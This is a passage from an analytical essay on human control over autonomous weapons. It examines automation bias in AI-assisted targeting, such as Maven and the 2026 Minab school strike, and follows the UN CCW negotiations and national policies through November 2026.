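ICRAC's first condition fails because the officer has no real awareness of the target area. The picture leaves out the half-dug ditch beside the lorry that would explain the pipes, and the officer won't know if a school bus pulls up after it was taken. The condition about deliberation also fails, because eight seconds may be enough to wonder about the tubes, but not to find out who lives nearby and weigh their lives against the value of one launcher. The officer doesn't need to take part, since the attack goes ahead if they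 look away. They can still abort it, but have little basis for deciding to.

Even accurate software can lead to many wrong attacks under human supervision. If the software proposes 200 targets a day and 95% are correct, ten are wrong. If the officer stops three of those, seven wrong attacks go ahead every day, and the army can still truthfully say that a person supervised each one.

Now suppose the army changes the button so that nothing happens until the officer presses "approve". This is an improvement, because the two men are now protected if the officer hesitates. It also restores the legal presumptions that protect civilians, which Sharkey complained a veto system undermines. But the officer still sees the same picture under the same time pressure, and after approving forty correct proposals that morning, may well approve this one.

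### Speed, and what human approval is worth

Soldiers have good reasons for wanting to skip the deliberation. An incoming missile leaves no time for it, though Sharkey already accepts automatic defences against missiles. Jamming is a harder case, because it can cut the operator's radio link. Sparrow told *Jacobin* that some Ukrainian drones can chase a person or a tank after an operator has designated it, in case the link is lost. He thought that a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026 might be similar. The *New York Times* had called it fully autonomous, but Sparrow doubted the label because people had decided that it would attack gas tanks and had chosen which petrol station to send it towards. Even so, people who choose a petrol station in advance cannot know who will be there when the drone arrives.

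The broadest military argument is about tempo. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a requirement for control, and proposes speaking of human command instead. The gains from automation can be large. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, needed twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand in the Iraq war.

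The war with Iran in 2026 showed what can go wrong even when people approve the targets. On 28 February, the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg's sources described a process in which people made the decision.

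Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a competing account, in which people and old data were at fault. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the target. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October. Both accounts imply that the people who approved the strike lacked the awareness that ICRAC asks for. The need for speed is also a weak excuse, because a school building does not move and the target was on a list for the first day of the war.

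Human approval can also fail because the people in charge accept a high rate of error. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, had only seconds to judge each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving operators more time would not have helped much.

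In the most relevant experiment, the same researchers asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

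This is encouraging for the view that training helps, but the cadets worked under easier conditions than Sharkey's Levels 3 and 4, because they committed to an answer before seeing the machine's. An officer who approves targets usually sees the machine's answer first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Better AI therefore strengthens Sharkey's worry about human supervisors, even though it weakens his claims about machines. The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, it did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

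Software might also help people supervise. After Minab, US Central Command and its partners made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. That could give an approving officer some of the awareness missing in February. It could also lead officers to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, and the West Point experiment did not test for that mistake.

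## How far have governments accepted the demand for human control?

Governments have accepted the phrase "human control" far more readily than any binding rule requiring it. Several have put a version of the idea in national policy, usually with room for interpretation. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and in November 2026 states again failed to agree to negotiate one.

### From the first talks to a draft text

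The Campaign got its first result within seven months of its launch. In November 2013 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. They held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Sharkey spoke at the first. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them.

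The group then talked for years without a clear goal. The Campaign hoped that the CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 would open negotiations on a treaty, but the parties gave the group only ten more days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots called this "shockingly short" of what the world needed. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a "rolling text", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts.

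Campaigners also worked through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In December 2024 the Assembly passed resolution 79/62, which led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. States outside the CCW could take part, and the discussions could cover ethics and security as well as the law of war. The consultations had no power to produce a treaty. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch briefing from Netherlands and You, noted that the experts in Geneva had their first three-year mandate and were to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

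They needed the extra year, but support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The words agreed in September 2026

The expert group finished early on 5 September 2026 with a report that no party blocked. In it, states affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists the accompanying measures. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit each operation's targets, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where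 feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

The limits on time and area, and the ability to stop an attack, are close to what Moyes and ICRAC had asked for. But the list leaves out ICRAC's condition that a person have enough time to think about each target.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported passages of the text. These changes removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Removing the reference to predictability matters most for human control, because a commander can hardly control a weapon without some idea of what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had failed to agree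 on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A government can therefore accept the text and still believe that its existing weapons programme complies.

### National policies

In November 2012, five months before the Campaign's launch, the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve each target, and officials decide what is "appropriate". The United States later promoted similar principles abroad. Breaking Defense (2023) described a non-binding American declaration on military AI, based on Pentagon policies, and quoted the State Department's view that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument.

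Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement, and that responsibility could not pass to a machine. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, so it accepted much of the campaigners' principle while rejecting their treaty.

A national policy can restrain an army without waiting for other countries to ratify a treaty, but it can change when the government does. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. On 29 October 2026, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, it voted against a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted against, while 163 states voted in favour and nine, including China, abstained. The vote shows that few governments openly opposed negotiations,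 though voting in favour did not commit a state to accepting a binding treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans for what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 set them beside the eventual decision:

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
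| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American government explained its plan in a paper dated 4 November. It said states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it immediately, without waiting for ratification. The government also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed is fair against a slow treaty, but it fits poorly with a plan that allowed three years for a first version.

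The seven countries on the other side argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting. The UK did not join them. Midway through the conference, the Campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), put the number at about 100.

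Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the supporters lost ground on the wording during the final night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly refused both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted the resulting text before dawn on 21 November.

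Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and part of this account comes from conversations in the corridors. The official final document doesn't name the states that objected. But Reuters also saw Russia repeatedly take the floor on the last day with objections and small amendments, and the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). So there is good evidence that Russia did most of the blocking that night. The United States had stated in writing that it opposed binding rules, but whether it would have stopped the conference by itself is less clear.

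Russia's reasons are harder to establish than America's. It has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. According to Løvold, the head of its delegation in Geneva reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives a simpler motive, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons. Their diplomats would be unlikely to describe it that way, but it is consistent with how both countries voted.

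The decision was still a small step forward. The experts wrote "elements" of an instrument under the 2023 mandate, and now they must write the instrument itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Thöni said that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Campaign called it "watered-down". The Campaign has the better case on binding law, because even if the experts write a complete text by 2028, a single government could still stop it from becoming a protocol.

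### Why a few states can stop a treaty

The CCW's parties take decisions by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that the other 127 support. The expert group works in the same way, which gives an objector two chances to stop a text, first in the group and then when the parties meet. The group's rolling text of December 2025 carried a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The consensus rule favours the states that want least, because they, unlike the others, can do without an agreement.

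It can also hold up ordinary business. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The consensus rule matters even though a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. Russia could let the others write a protocol and then stay out, but the protocol would still put pressure on countries outside it by making their weapons look illegitimate and perhaps by making allies reluctant to cooperate with them. A government that expects this pressure has a reason to block the protocol.

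The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. Japan argued in 2024 that rules need the participation of the states that have the technology. A treaty without Russia, China and the United States would bind mostly countries that were not planning to build such weapons in large numbers. But supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took their negotiations outside the CCW and got treaties in 1997 and 2008. Those three powers never joined either treaty, but the mine ban still changed the behaviour of many armies. Løvold and other campaigners now want to take the same route for autonomous weapons. After thirteen years the case for it is strong, because the CCW has so far kept the major powers at the talks without getting them to accept any new limit.

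### Sharkey's own influence

In two impact case studies, the University of Sheffield claimed that Sharkey deserved some of the credit. British universities write these documents for national research assessments to show that their research has had effects outside academia. The Sheffield studies quote UN officials and a Nobel laureate. This testimony is good evidence that Sharkey had access to diplomats and that they took him seriously, because people close to the talks are well placed to notice whose arguments diplomats were discussing.

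It is weaker evidence that Sharkey changed what governments did. The university chose the witnesses and had no reason to look for diplomats who thought he had made little difference. It also had a financial reason to present a collective effort as the result of its own professor's research, because assessors' scores affect how much public research money a university receives. Witnesses also cannot easily know what would have happened without him. Human Rights Watch had published its own case for a ban in 2012, and Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium in 2013, the year the CCW took up the subject.

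ICRAC's founders asked for international discussions four years before governments agreed to hold them, so Sharkey very likely helped get the subject onto the agenda. His effect on the text is much harder to trace. The clause on automation bias matches the research he summarised for diplomats in 2018, but psychologists and armed forces had known about the problem for decades. Any delegation could have proposed the clause. By November 2026 other people were speaking for the movement. The Associated Press quoted Stop Killer Robots, Lex International and the Future of Life Institute, and mentioned neither Sharkey nor ICRAC.

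The Foundation does not appear in any of these accounts of the CCW talks.

### The House of Lords inquiry as a check

The House of Lords inquiry of 2023 is a more independent test, because its members had no stake in Sharkey's reputation and heard from people who disagreed with him. Their report, *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, accepted a good part of what he and other critics had told them. It called on the government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life and to adopt a working definition of such weapons. Sharkey and Moyes had disagreed at the inquiry about how to define them.

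The committee did not adopt his main demand, a ban. It called for an "effective international instrument" and left open whether this should be a binding treaty or a non-binding text. Where the committee agreed with him, its report doesn't show that he persuaded it, since Moyes and others had also argued for human control.

The government conceded even less in its reply of February 2024. It repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and promised "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is looser than the committee's, because the ministry decides how much involvement each context needs. The government declined to adopt a definition, partly because one might soon become outdated, and saw no need for a new treaty on top of existing humanitarian law. Britain's absence from the fifty-state call in October 2026 suggests that its policy on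 a treaty had not moved far despite a change of government.
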